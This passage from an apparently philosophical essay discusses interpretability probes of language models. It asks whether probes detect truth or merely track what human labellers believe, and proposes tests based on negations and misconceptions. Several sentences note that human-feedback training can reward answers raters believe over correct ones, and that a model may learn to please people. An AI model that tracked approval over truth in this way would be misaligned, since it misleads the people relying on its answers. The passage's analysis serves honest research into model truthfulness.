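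The octopus argument is therefore weak against a model's states about code it can run or objects it can see. It has more force for states about Roman emperors or distant stars, because a camera or a web browser does not give the model more direct contact with them. But historians also know the emperors mainly through texts and other traces, so a lack of direct contact cannot by itself rule out thoughts about them.

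### When the labels record what people believe

In the Othello experiments, the labels came from a program that would be wrong about the board only if its code had a mistake. Atlases are almost as reliable about cities. But for many properties of interest, the only labels are people's judgments. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg discuss a 2017 network trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its units showed whether a review was positive, and fixing that unit at 0 or 1 made the network write negative or positive text. They describe the unit as a model of the writer's state of mind, but the labels recorded what readers thought. If a disappointed customer writes politely, readers may misjudge how the customer felt, and the unit may still match their label.

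The problem is worse for probes meant to detect whether a model's internal states mark a statement as true. Suppose people label 1,000 statements and get 50 of them wrong. A probe that tracked the truth perfectly would agree with 950 labels, while one that tracked what the labellers believed would agree with all 1,000. Training therefore favours the second probe, and an unusually high score may mean that the probe has learned human opinion. The same applies to human feedback. In Williams's example, raters who have not heard about Kraków would reward the answer "Warsaw".

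Some tests do not require knowing which statements are true. A statement and its negation cannot both be true, so a probe that classifies both as true is wrong about one of them. Millière and Buckner report that Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann used negations to test two methods for detecting truth in language models. Probes trained on ordinary statements did worse than chance on their negations. The probes may have learned to recognise something like a simple positive sentence that could appear on Wikipedia. Like Regnault's comparison of thermometers, the test exposed a fault without a separate measure of the quantity.

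Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that a state should meet before we treat it as belief-like. It should be accurate and coherent, the same method of reading it should work across topics, and the model should use it. Researchers can test coherence and use without knowing which statements are true. But passing those two tests would not be enough to show that the state tracks truth, because a state that tracked the opinions of sensible people could also be coherent, and a model that had learned to please those people would use it.

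To tell whether a probe tracks truth or opinion, researchers need cases where the two differ in a known way. They could use common misconceptions, or give the labellers less information than the model has. For example, a model might process a long record of an experiment while the labellers read only a misleading summary. A probe trained on uncontroversial statements could then be tested on the experiment's result, and someone who had read the full record could check whether the probe followed the facts or the summary. This test still depends on a separate way of finding out the truth, and it becomes weaker as the questions move further from those that people can answer. If nobody can find out whether a statement is true, a probe that tracks its truth and one that tracks what well-informed people would believe may pass the same tests.
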